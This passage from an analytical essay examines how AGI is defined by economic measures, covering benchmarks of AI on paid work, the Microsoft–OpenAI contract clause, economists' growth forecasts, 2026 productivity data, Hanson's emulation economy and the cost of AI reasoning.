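Suppose that 60 of a country's 100 workers farm, and each of the other 40 earns twice as much as a farmer. Engineers then invent machines that can do all the farming. Most of the farmers move to other occupations, such as nursing, teaching and repairing the machines. Three keep farming by hand for customers who prefer food grown that way. Machines still can't do any other job.

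| Weights | Farming's share | Work machines can do |
|---|---|---|
| Workers before the machines | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Wages before the machines | 60 of 140 | 43% |
| Workers after the machines | 3 of 100 | 3% |

The machines are the same in every row. If "most" means more than half, they can do most work by the first measure but not by the other two. The choice of measure matters for OpenAI's definition because "economically valuable" suggests weighting jobs by wages, and wages change when machines take over work.

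Something similar happened in the United States, where about 40 percent of workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now. Nobody thinks tractors and combine harvesters were a large part of AGI, partly because people found other work, much of it new. The MIT Work of the Future Task Force (2020) found that more than 60 percent of the jobs people did in 2018 had not been invented in 1940.

If forecasters keep updating the weights, AGI may always seem far away, because people move into work that machines can't do. If they fix the weights, as LEAP does by referring to 2025, the definition stays the same but becomes less relevant. By 2045, AI might do everything that office workers did in 2025, while most people work in occupations created since. LEAP panelists could then correctly say that AGI had arrived, even though a young person looking for a job might hardly notice.

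A better definition would fix the list of jobs and require the AI to learn a new job about as quickly as a person could. The second condition would exclude the farm machines, however many farmers they replaced. It would also make the definition harder to apply, since someone would have to choose the new jobs.

One simple way to settle the list is to ask people about their current jobs. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that over half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. The staff may know more about AI, but they also have different jobs. Of Anthropic's staff, 59 percent said that AI cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of Americans who use AI at work. The staff's expectations about their own work are therefore a poor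 guide to other people's work.

### Able to replace, or actually replacing

Nilsson tests whether AI is able to automate jobs, not whether anyone has used it to do so. This leads to earlier dates for AGI, because firms can take years to adopt a system that works. Grace and colleagues and LEAP also ask about ability.

Definitions of AGI that limit the AI's cost track the actual replacement of workers more closely than those that require only the ability to replace them, though sometimes only slightly. If a bookkeeper costs $40 an hour, an AI that charged $200 for the same work could still count as AGI under LEAP's definition, but few firms would replace the bookkeeper at that price unless they needed the work done very fast. To count as HLMI, the AI would have to cost less than $40. This difference between the definitions might not matter for long. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the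 compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year. If prices fell as fast, the AI would match the bookkeeper's wage after about a year and a half.

Some jobs may stay with people even if machines could do them better. A law may require a human judge, and a family may want a human priest at a funeral. Grace and colleagues tell respondents to ignore aspects of work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member. The 2019 survey likewise excludes tasks that law or culture restricts to people.

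It is hard to decide which jobs to exclude from the definition because people want a human to do them. Computers have played chess better than the world champion since the late 1990s, but audiences still prefer to watch people play. Patients might want a human therapist because people understand them better, which would mean that the AI still lacks an ability. But they might instead want sympathy from someone who has suffered too, which no ability would let an AI provide. Excluding too many such jobs makes AGI easy to reach, while including them all may make it impossible. This is a small problem while these jobs are a small part of the economy. But if machines did everything else, people might spend most of their money on work they wanted from other people, and these jobs could become the majority.

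A replacement definition can also overlook AI that changes work without replacing anyone. The economist Brynjolfsson (2022) distinguishes AI that automates labor from AI that augments it by helping people do more. Suppose AI makes architects ten times as productive but can't finish a design without them. It may not count as progress toward AGI under a definition that requires unaided machines to do the whole job. Brynjolfsson also fears that aiming for human-like AI will encourage companies to replace workers instead of helping them, which could concentrate wealth and power.

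The strongest reason to require that AI actually replace human labor is that this criterion doesn't depend on anyone's test. But evidence of replacement comes late and is ambiguous. A firm that can automate its bookkeeping may lay off nobody and leave jobs unfilled when people retire. In official statistics, it looks much like a firm that isn't hiring because its sales are falling. Aguilera Briones found that he couldn't use economic definitions to determine whether current systems were AGI, because the sources he examined had no evidence of AI substituting for labor.

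A forecaster who defines AGI by the replacement of human labor still has to either wait for evidence from the economy or test the ability directly and accept some of the problems of benchmarks.

### Testing AI on paid work

Several groups have tried to get most of the benefits of both. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, released in September 2025, covers 44 mainly digital occupations that account for a lot of wages in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A typical task took an expert about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which.

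The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 that December and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, which gave a very different impression. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural plans, animated videos, small games and data analyses. The average project had taken 29 hours and cost about $630. Each AI agent got the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent at the time, Manus, succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5 percent). Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, succeeded on 9.

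These two benchmarks appeared about a month apart, and both tested AI on realistic paid work. Someone who read only the first could have concluded that AI was about as good as professionals at office work, and someone who read only the second that it could do almost none. Three differences explain much of the gap:

- GDPval mostly asks for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well. Many of the freelance projects require video, sound or 3D models.
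- A GDPval task is one clearly specified piece of a job. A freelance project is a complete product that may contain dozens of files, and one corrupted file can make it worthless.
- In GDPval, the AI needs to match another piece of work. In the Remote Labor Index, a client has to be willing to accept it.

Neither percentage measures the share of all work that AI could do. A score of 83 percent on GDPval doesn't mean that AI could do 83 percent of a lawyer's job, because the job also includes finding out what the client wants, noticing when the instructions are wrong and taking responsibility for the outcome. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI could do all freelance work. Its early scores are too old to describe present agents, but they still show how much the choice of paid work affects the results.

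A larger study covers more occupations but easier work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect the leading models to reach success rates of 88 to 97 percent on most text-based tasks by 2030.

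They also found that AI had been improving across many tasks at once, rather than mastering one narrow group after another. If so, AI may do nearly all text-based work fairly soon after it does "most" of it, and it would matter less which word a definition uses. But they only require AI's work to be of minimally sufficient quality, whereas LEAP requires AI to outperform a professional who is better than 90% of her colleagues. The 2030 figures are therefore not a forecast of AGI in LEAP's sense.

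All of these benchmarks use tasks that researchers chose in advance. *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge designs several days of remote work for the AI. She might train it as a call center operator, then have it take calls and respond to feedback. The AI passes if it does as well as a skilled person. Developers can't easily train an AI for the test because they don't know which job the judge will choose, so the AI has to learn something new.

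A single trial with one judge and one job would prove little, however. A system able to do 90 percent of remote jobs would pass a trial in a randomly chosen job 90 percent of the time, but it would pass all of 20 such trials in different jobs only 12 percent of the time. A system able to do 99 percent of the jobs would pass all 20 about 82 percent of the time. Paying people for several days of attention in each of 20 trials would be expensive, but far less so than training a leading model.

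### The clause in Microsoft's contract

For several years, a lot of money depended on how OpenAI defined AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and much more later, in return for rights to its technology and a share of its revenue. Those rights covered only technology that came before AGI. OpenAI's board would use the definition in the company's charter to decide when it had reached AGI.

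OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it. The phrase "most economically valuable work" left much open to dispute. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had privately agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion. METR lists this test among the definitions based on economic effects.

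Profit is much easier to measure than the share of human work that AI can do, and Microsoft could be sure of a return before it lost its rights, but it is a poor definition of AGI. Alphabet made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, and its search engine was not considered AGI. A company could also build a system that did every job and earn very little from it if rivals sold something similar at cost. The reported wording also referred to the ability to generate profits, so the companies could still have disagreed about a forecast of future sales.

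OpenAI and Microsoft changed the arrangement in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. The revenue share would end once the panel confirmed AGI. The new terms took the decision away from OpenAI's board but gave the panel no public test to apply, so the experts might have faced the same questions about tasks, weights and adoption as forecasters.

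In April 2026 the companies amended the contract again. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technological progress, so the payments no longer depended on whether it had achieved AGI. That September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here.

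## Forecasting economic effects

A forecaster who has to wait for the economy to show that AGI has arrived could instead forecast the economy directly. Transformative AI, the target of Cotra's forecast, is of this kind. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first defined it by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Because that left a lot to judgment, he added a second definition, which an AI could meet in any of three ways:

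- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016.
- It is itself the main cause of the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Only the second definition is about replacing workers. An AI that sped up science enormously but couldn't run a shop would still be transformative. Karnofsky thought an AI that met the second definition would quite likely meet the first, but noted that neither strictly implies the other.

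Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would raise economic growth tenfold. Kokotajlo's 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* quotes her condition, "assuming that it is used everywhere that it would be economically profitable". A rise in growth from 3 percent a year to 30 percent would cut the time output takes to double from about 23 years to less than three. But the condition means that the definition describes the software's potential effect. If every government banned the software, it would still be transformative while growth stayed at 3 percent, so GDP figures alone could not show whether a forecast of transformative AI was correct.

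Anyone can check an unconditional forecast of economic growth. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave a median of about 2055 to 2060 for when US growth would exceed 5 percent, presumably because of AGI. He had to predict both what AI would be able to do and how much it would affect growth.

### From a capability to more output

A new AI capability raises output only after firms adopt it and reorganize their work around it. Even then, the tasks that AI can't do may limit how much firms produce, and falling prices change how much the automated work counts toward total output.

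Suppose a firm of ten people prepares environmental permits for wind farms. Each permit takes 80 hours of desk work and 20 hours of fieldwork. The ten work 20,000 hours a year between them, so they complete 200 permits. Then the firm gets an AI that does all the desk work at almost no cost:

| Situation | Permits a year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 200 | – |
| AI does the desk work, but the firm still has only two people in the field | 200 | 0% |
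| All ten people work in the field, but the government office can review only 300 permits | 300 | +50% |
| All ten work in the field and the office keeps up | 1,000 | +400% |

AI does 80 percent of the work in every row after the first. Output doesn't rise at all until the firm reorganizes, and then it rises by half, because reviewers are scarce. A faster AI wouldn't help. If AI takes over a share s of the work and people move into the rest, with no other bottleneck, output can rise at most to

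1 / (1 − s)

times its old level. That is 5 times when s is 80 percent and 20 times when it is 95 percent. There is no limit when s reaches 100 percent, so the last few tasks matter far more than the first.

Suppose the firm used to charge $100 an hour, so a permit cost $10,000. If competition brings the price down to the cost of the fieldwork, a permit now costs $2,000. In the third row, the firm's revenue then falls from $2 million to $600,000, even though it produces 50 percent more permits. Statisticians who adjust for prices would record the extra permits. But desk work is now almost free, so making it even cheaper would add almost nothing to output.

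The formula also shows how much the definitions of transformative AI differ. An AI that could do half of all paid work would satisfy Karnofsky's clause about wages. Automating that work would by itself at most double output, which would add about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth if spread over 20 years. For growth to approach 30 percent a year, AI would have to do nearly all work or greatly speed up the invention of new technology.

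The economist Daron Acemoglu made a well-known low estimate. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, he projects that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years, while scenarios by Anton Korinek reach growth of 18 percent a year. Acemoglu assumed that firms could profitably use AI for about 4.6 percent of tasks, weighted by their share of the economy, and that this would lower the cost of those tasks by about 15.4 percent:

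0.046 × 0.154 ≈ 0.0071

If the share of tasks were 50 percent and the saving 30 percent, the same multiplication would give 15 percent over the decade, or about 1.4 percent a year. Much of his pessimism therefore comes from a modest view of what AI will be able to do profitably within ten years.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti put more weight on bottlenecks, which they call "weak links". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that in their paper AI makes output about 4 percent higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might be detectable only some time after 2100. The 4 percent gain is roughly 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. But their model also lets AI invent new ideas, and under other assumptions about automation its growth rate passes 20 percent and keeps rising. The forecast therefore depends on assumptions that the forecaster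 has to supply.

### Electric motors and software

Many economists expect these steps to take decades because they took decades with electricity. In 1900 a typical factory had one steam engine, which turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. The first factories to electrify often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, so they gained little. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and build lighter factories on a single floor.

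Taking full advantage of electric motors usually required a new factory building, and owners had little reason to abandon an old one that still made money. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and about half by 1920. Manufacturing productivity then grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David used this history in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet made much difference to productivity, though they soon did. In *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, an interview by the economist Paul Krugman, Erik Brynjolfsson recalls that *Time* honored the desktop computer in about 1982, but that productivity growth didn't rise to about 3 percent a year until the 1990s.

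Software spreads faster than wiring, but the permit firm would still have to retrain its desk staff and the government would still have to hire reviewers. AI might help by planning the retraining or checking the permits. Electric motors could not help with their own adoption in this way, which is probably the most important difference between the two cases. The lag was already shorter for computers than for electricity, so a forecaster who assumes another 30 or 40 years is relying on the slower precedent.

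### What five groups expect

The most detailed evidence about economic forecasts comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026), a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It questioned 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts finished it, so those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

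Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can handle almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, finishes years of research in months or days, and can run robots in any home or factory.

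A capability counted only if AI could do the job as cheaply and reliably as people do now, whether or not anyone was using AI for it. On average, the economists assigned a probability of 38.6 percent to the slow scenario, 47.4 percent to the moderate one and 14 percent to the rapid one. The probability for the slow scenario already looks high for programming, because METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for a model released in February 2026, though METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance jobs.

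Respondents then forecast the US economy twice, once taking everything into account and once assuming the rapid scenario. Labor force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025. In the table of median forecasts, "AI experts" combines the company staff and the policy researchers.

| Group | Yearly GDP growth, late 2040s | Same, if AI progress is rapid | Participation in 2050 | Same, if AI progress is rapid |
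|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Growth had averaged 2.4 percent over the previous five years, and the economists expected 2.5 percent for 2030. With rapid progress, in which robots could work in any factory and AI had surpassed every paralegal, they expected 3.3 percent, only about one percentage point above that average. No group's median forecast was close to 30 percent.

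The economists forecast a more dramatic effect on employment. They expected labor force participation in 2050 to be 4.2 percentage points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. That is about 11 million people in an adult population of about 270 million, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate would not reflect most of this effect, and the economists expected it to be only 6 percent in the rapid scenario.

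The economists most often attributed the small effect on growth to slow and uneven adoption. They expected generative AI to assist with about 10 percent of working hours in 2030, or 24 percent if progress was rapid, up from an estimated 3 percent in 2024. Their other explanations included aging populations, trade wars, and shortages of chips and power. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs.

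Karger and colleagues admit that respondents may have relied too much on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently next to the questions. They also compared the results with the LEAP panel's answers from February 2026. The panelists thought the rapid scenario more likely, but their economic forecasts were hardly different. People seem able to revise their view of AI a good deal without revising their view of the economy.

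### Disagreement with capability held fixed

The survey can show whether people disagree more about AI or about its effects. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected published forecasts and concluded that the disagreement was mainly about how fast AI would improve. Karger and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They split the variation in the economists' forecasts of GDP growth for 2030 into four parts:

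| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth, within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Disagreement about effects is therefore about 50 times as large as disagreement about capability. For participation in 2050, the figures are 39.7 percent for effects and 0.2 percent for capability. A rough calculation shows why. The middle half of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 to 20 percent. If rapid progress adds about one point to growth, moving from the lower probability to the higher one raises the growth forecast by only 0.13 points. But when they all assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ran from 2.9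 to 4.5 percent, a range of 1.6 points.

This is good evidence about economists, but it does less to refute Cunningham, who was comparing economists with people inside the AI industry. If most economists think that even rapid progress adds only a percentage point to growth, disagreement about the chance of rapid progress can't make their growth forecasts differ much. The rapid scenario also covers everything from AI that barely qualifies to superintelligence. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two economists who gave different forecasts for it may have been imagining different AI systems. They think this happened only to a limited extent, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking than in robotics.

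The largest share in the table is each economist's own uncertainty. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist's 80 percent range for growth in the late 2040s was 1 to 7 percent. At the bottom of that range, growth would be slower than today's even with AI that outperforms people at most tasks. Economists remain uncertain about AI's effect on the economy even when they are told what it will be able to do, so their forecasts give little support to the idea that economic effects are the predictable part.

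### Why argument has not settled it

Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes attempts to bring the two sides together. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 percent and the median AI expert 25 percent. The participants then read one another's arguments and could win rewards for explaining their reasoning clearly and for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent, while the AI experts' was still 25 percent.

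The institute then had a smaller group of 22 people with opposing views on AI spend 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarize each other's arguments to the other side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either.

The article's author, who doubts that growth will explode, thinks that the arguments on both sides are weak and that people's starting beliefs come from a lifetime of other evidence. This is plausible. If an argument is 1.5 times as likely to seem convincing in a world headed for explosive growth as in one that isn't, it should move one person from 5 percent to about 7 percent and another from 25 to 33, leaving them still far apart. The author concedes that the explanation is partly circular, because an argument that persuades nobody is weak by definition. The tournament question also combined capability with economic effect, so a superforecaster's answer of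 2.5 percent could reflect doubt about either or both.

Recent writing separates the two more clearly. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They regard 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. For growth to reach double digits, they argue, five things must all happen:

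- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI produces.
- Somebody can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

Moll and Imas also suggest thinking about levels of income before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. One that grows by 16.6 percent a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. Converting rates to levels is a useful check on casual forecasts of 15 percent growth, although a large increase isn't necessarily impossible. They also show that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labor.

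The second and third conditions concern demand, which technologists tend to discuss least. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle discusses Anthropic's three scenarios for yearly growth, of 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent, the last with 12 percent unemployment. She objects that such studies examine how AI could raise productivity but rarely what people would want the extra output for. In the permit example, 1,000 permits are worth something only if somebody wants to build 1,000 wind farms.

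Moll and Imas have bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet has a clear threshold and deadline, but they would still win it if growth reached 12 percent, which would contradict their essay.

### The case against GDP

Kokotajlo objects that a correct forecast of GDP might come too late to be useful. He is concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI could cause both this loss and faster economic growth, but he sees no reason to expect the two at the same time, because they might require different capabilities and take different amounts of time.

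Several of Kokotajlo's scenarios depend on cost and speed. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might pay for its advice. Faster growth across the whole economy requires new factories and products, which could take years, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. Governments might also keep their best AI secret, so that it never reaches the market. Kokotajlo cites a precedent, arguing that European powers already dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas by 1700, well before world growth picked up strongly around 1850. He admits that people could find historical cases that point the other way.

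The best reply comes from Paul Christiano, who expects growth to accelerate first. Kokotajlo reports this reply in a later comment on another site's copy of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. Christiano thinks companies will develop AI products much faster than past products. They could then deploy each generation widely enough to speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one exists. Kokotajlo found this helpful but didn't change his position. He did agree that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP, in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy.

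Christiano's reply depends on the lags already described. GDP will give some warning if firms can reorganize within months, but not if they take ten years. Kokotajlo's argument against relying on GDP as an alarm is stronger, because he only has to show that the warning might come too late. An AI company with $100 billion in yearly revenue would account for at most about a third of a percent of US output. Kokotajlo thought the market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly better indicator. But his argument doesn't make GDP a bad thing to forecast for someone who wants to know about incomes or tax revenue.

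### The figures for 2026

The latest US productivity growth figures are above the economists' central forecast. On November 5, the government estimated that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown at a yearly rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), dated December 8, raised the estimate to 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020. Growth over the year was 2.4 percent, up from 2.1 percent in the bureau's earlier *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

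The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected productivity growth to average 2.0 percent a year in the five years to 2030, or 2.5 percent with moderate AI progress and 3.2 percent with rapid progress. Growth over the past year is therefore closest to the moderate scenario. But the third-quarter figure was revised by 1.3 points, which is more than the 1.2-point gap between the central and rapid forecasts. If yearly growth usually differs from its average by about 1.5 points for ordinary reasons, a five-year average would differ by about 0.7 points, so even in 2030 it would be hard to tell the rapid forecast from the central one. Productivity has also grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, a period that includes three years before ChatGPT, and the average since 1947 is 2.2 percent.

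The employment figures are just as hard to interpret. Hours worked did not change in the third quarter although output grew quickly, which could reflect either AI or cautious hiring. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Economists expect labor force participation to be 61 percent at the start of 2030. It was about 62 percent in February 2026, and more than a third of the expected decline from early 2025 had already happened. Retirement also lowers participation.

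Studies of particular workers are more informative, but they conflict. Brynjolfsson and two co-authors, cited by Karger and colleagues, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but the decline was not linked to whether a worker's firm had adopted AI. If AI caused the decline, firms that used it should have cut more of these jobs than firms that didn't.

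## How the form of AGI changes its economic effects

When Karger and colleagues asked economists about 2030, they described what AI might be able to do by then, but not how engineers would build it. A good argument for this approach is that an employer choosing between a person and a machine cares what each can do, how fast and reliably it works, what it costs and how many are available. If a transformer and an unknown successor were equal in all these respects, firms would use them in the same way. Forecasters can also extrapolate these quantities without knowing what the next design will be, as Farmer and Lafond did with the cost of solar panels.

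*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that takes a path for AI's capabilities, supplied by the user, and calculates the effects on GDP, wages and unemployment. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Almost 20 percent of cognitive workers then have no job, and workers as a whole receive 45 percent of all income instead of 60.

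The argument works well for a system with published prices. The price and speed of a system that nobody has built are also unknown, and its form may be the best basis for estimating them. One way to see how much form matters is to take a forecast that assumes a particular form and check which of its results would hold without that assumption.

### *The Age of Em*

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the most detailed forecast of this sort. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he assumes that the first human-level AIs will be "ems", computer copies of particular human brains, of the kind described in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. He also assumes that scientists will still understand brains too poorly to redesign them, and that every other kind of AI will be less than halfway to human ability.

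His argument about wages goes back to an earlier essay, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), in which he imagines a contract lawyer who has become an em:

1. She can make a copy of herself that has all her training and can start work at once.
2. She will agree to this if the copy could earn enough to pay for its hardware and still find life worth living. The copy can borrow the money for the hardware and repay it from its wages.
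3. Even if only a few ems think this way, they will go on making copies until the wages of contract lawyers fall to the lowest amount that any of them will accept.
4. Many other lawyers then lose their jobs, although the total number of lawyers has risen.

In the book, Hanson estimates that scans of about 1,000 people would provide enough competition to push almost all wages to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. If those cost 50 cents an hour, almost all ems would earn at most about $2 an hour. The number of ems could grow as fast as factories could build computers, and the economy might double every few weeks. He also expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, which he thinks would typically be 1,000 times human speed. A 2,000-hour work year would then cost about the same at that speed as at human speed, but it would take only two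 hours.

The argument about wages doesn't need a copied brain, only a skilled worker that is cheap to copy. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument for AGI in general: if the supply of workers grows much faster than railroads and other physical capital, each extra worker adds less, and wages fall. An earlier paper by Hanson, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, also covers both ems and AI that engineers design from scratch. In its simplest model, the economy's yearly growth rate is

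g = (a + l × h + s × d) / (1 − k − s)

Here a is general technical progress (1 percent a year), h is human population growth (1.5 percent a year), and d is the rate at which computer prices fall (about 35 percent a year in logarithms, or a halving every two years). The weights of human labor, computers and other capital in production are l, s and k. At first l is 0.25, s is 0.02 and k is 0.5, and the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year. Once machines can do every human job, labor's weight moves to computers, so l falls to 0, s rises to 0.27, and growth rises to 45 percent a year.

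The value of d depends on the machines' design, although the formula has no term for design. Since nobody can redesign an em, ems get cheaper mainly when hardware does. Other AI also gets cheaper through better algorithms, which Genewein and colleagues estimate cut its cost by a factor of about three each year. With that figure for d, the economy would double about every six months instead of every 18 months. This difference comes entirely from the form of AGI, but neither number is a sensible forecast, because the model assumes that firms can build factories and computers instantly.

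Hanson's other results vary in how much they depend on emulation:

| Result in *The Age of Em* | Does it require copied brains? |
|---|---|
| Wages fall close to the cost of hardware | No, only workers that are cheap to copy |
| The number of workers grows as fast as factories build computers | No |
| Training one worker is enough to supply millions | No, any software has this advantage |
| Work at 1,000 times human speed costs no more | Not necessarily, but many chips must be able to share the calculation |
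| Most wages go to copies of about 1,000 people | Yes |
| Workers want leisure, and retire within a few centuries of subjective time | Yes |
| Wages become a larger share of world income | Yes, and the law must let ems keep their wages |

The last result is the opposite of the one in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. An em earns a wage, whereas the company that owns a language model keeps what the model earns. Two economies could therefore produce the same goods with the same number of machines, while labor's share of income in official statistics rose in the one that used ems and fell in the one that used language models.

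In a review for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan thought that Hanson exaggerated the difference between ems and other AI. He argued that employers would copy humble workaholics with little personal life, so ems would behave much less like typical people than the book suggests. He also expected zoning, scarce resources and any important job that ems did badly to prevent the economy from doubling every month, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. His objection about growth applies to any cheap worker, so it also applies to forecasts that don't specify the form of AGI.

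### Two systems with equal ability

Suppose two AI systems can each review a contract as well as a person who takes an hour and costs $40. System A costs $200 per contract, five times the human wage, and system B costs 40 cents, a hundredth of it. Both are within the cost limit in LEAP's definition of AGI. A company has three kinds of contract it might want reviewed each year:

| Contracts | Value of each review | Without AI | With system A | With system B |
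|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 urgent ones, needed within minutes | $500 | Nobody reviews them | AI | AI |
| 1,000 ordinary ones | $60 | People | People | AI |
| 50,000 minor ones | $2 | Nobody reviews them | Nobody | AI |

System A adds 20 reviews without replacing anyone. System B does all 51,020 reviews, leaving none for people, and the company's spending on reviews falls from $40,000 to about $20,400.

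Reliability can matter as much as price. If a person has to spend three minutes checking each review, that adds $2 to its cost. System B then costs $2.40 per contract, so the company gives up the 50,000 minor reviews. Even so, its staff spend only 51 hours checking reviews, compared with the 1,000 hours they used to spend doing them.

If prices fell threefold a year, system A would take almost six years to become as cheap as system B. A forecaster who correctly predicted when AI could review contracts, but didn't know which kind of system would do it, could be wrong by years about when the jobs would disappear.

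### The price of thinking longer

Such differences occur because many AI systems give better answers when they do more calculation per question. A reasoning model can write a longer chain of thought, or make several attempts and compare them. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88 percent on ARC Prize's first set of puzzles, at a cost that ARC Prize estimated at about $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent for $11.64 per puzzle, almost 390 times less. Developers had probably improved their systems on ARC puzzles in particular, so the cost of ordinary work is unlikely to have fallen as fast.

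Models released within months of each other can also differ widely in price. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on AI research and development, and *PhysDesignBench* (2026) tested them on physics engineering. The second pair of figures comes from its reimplementation tasks:

| Benchmark | Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Final Scores* | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.790 | $89.90 |
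| *Beyond Final Scores* | GPT-5.5 | 0.772 | $16.50 |
| *PhysDesignBench* | GPT-6 Astra | 0.417 | $32.98 |
| *PhysDesignBench* | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.399 | $4.59 |

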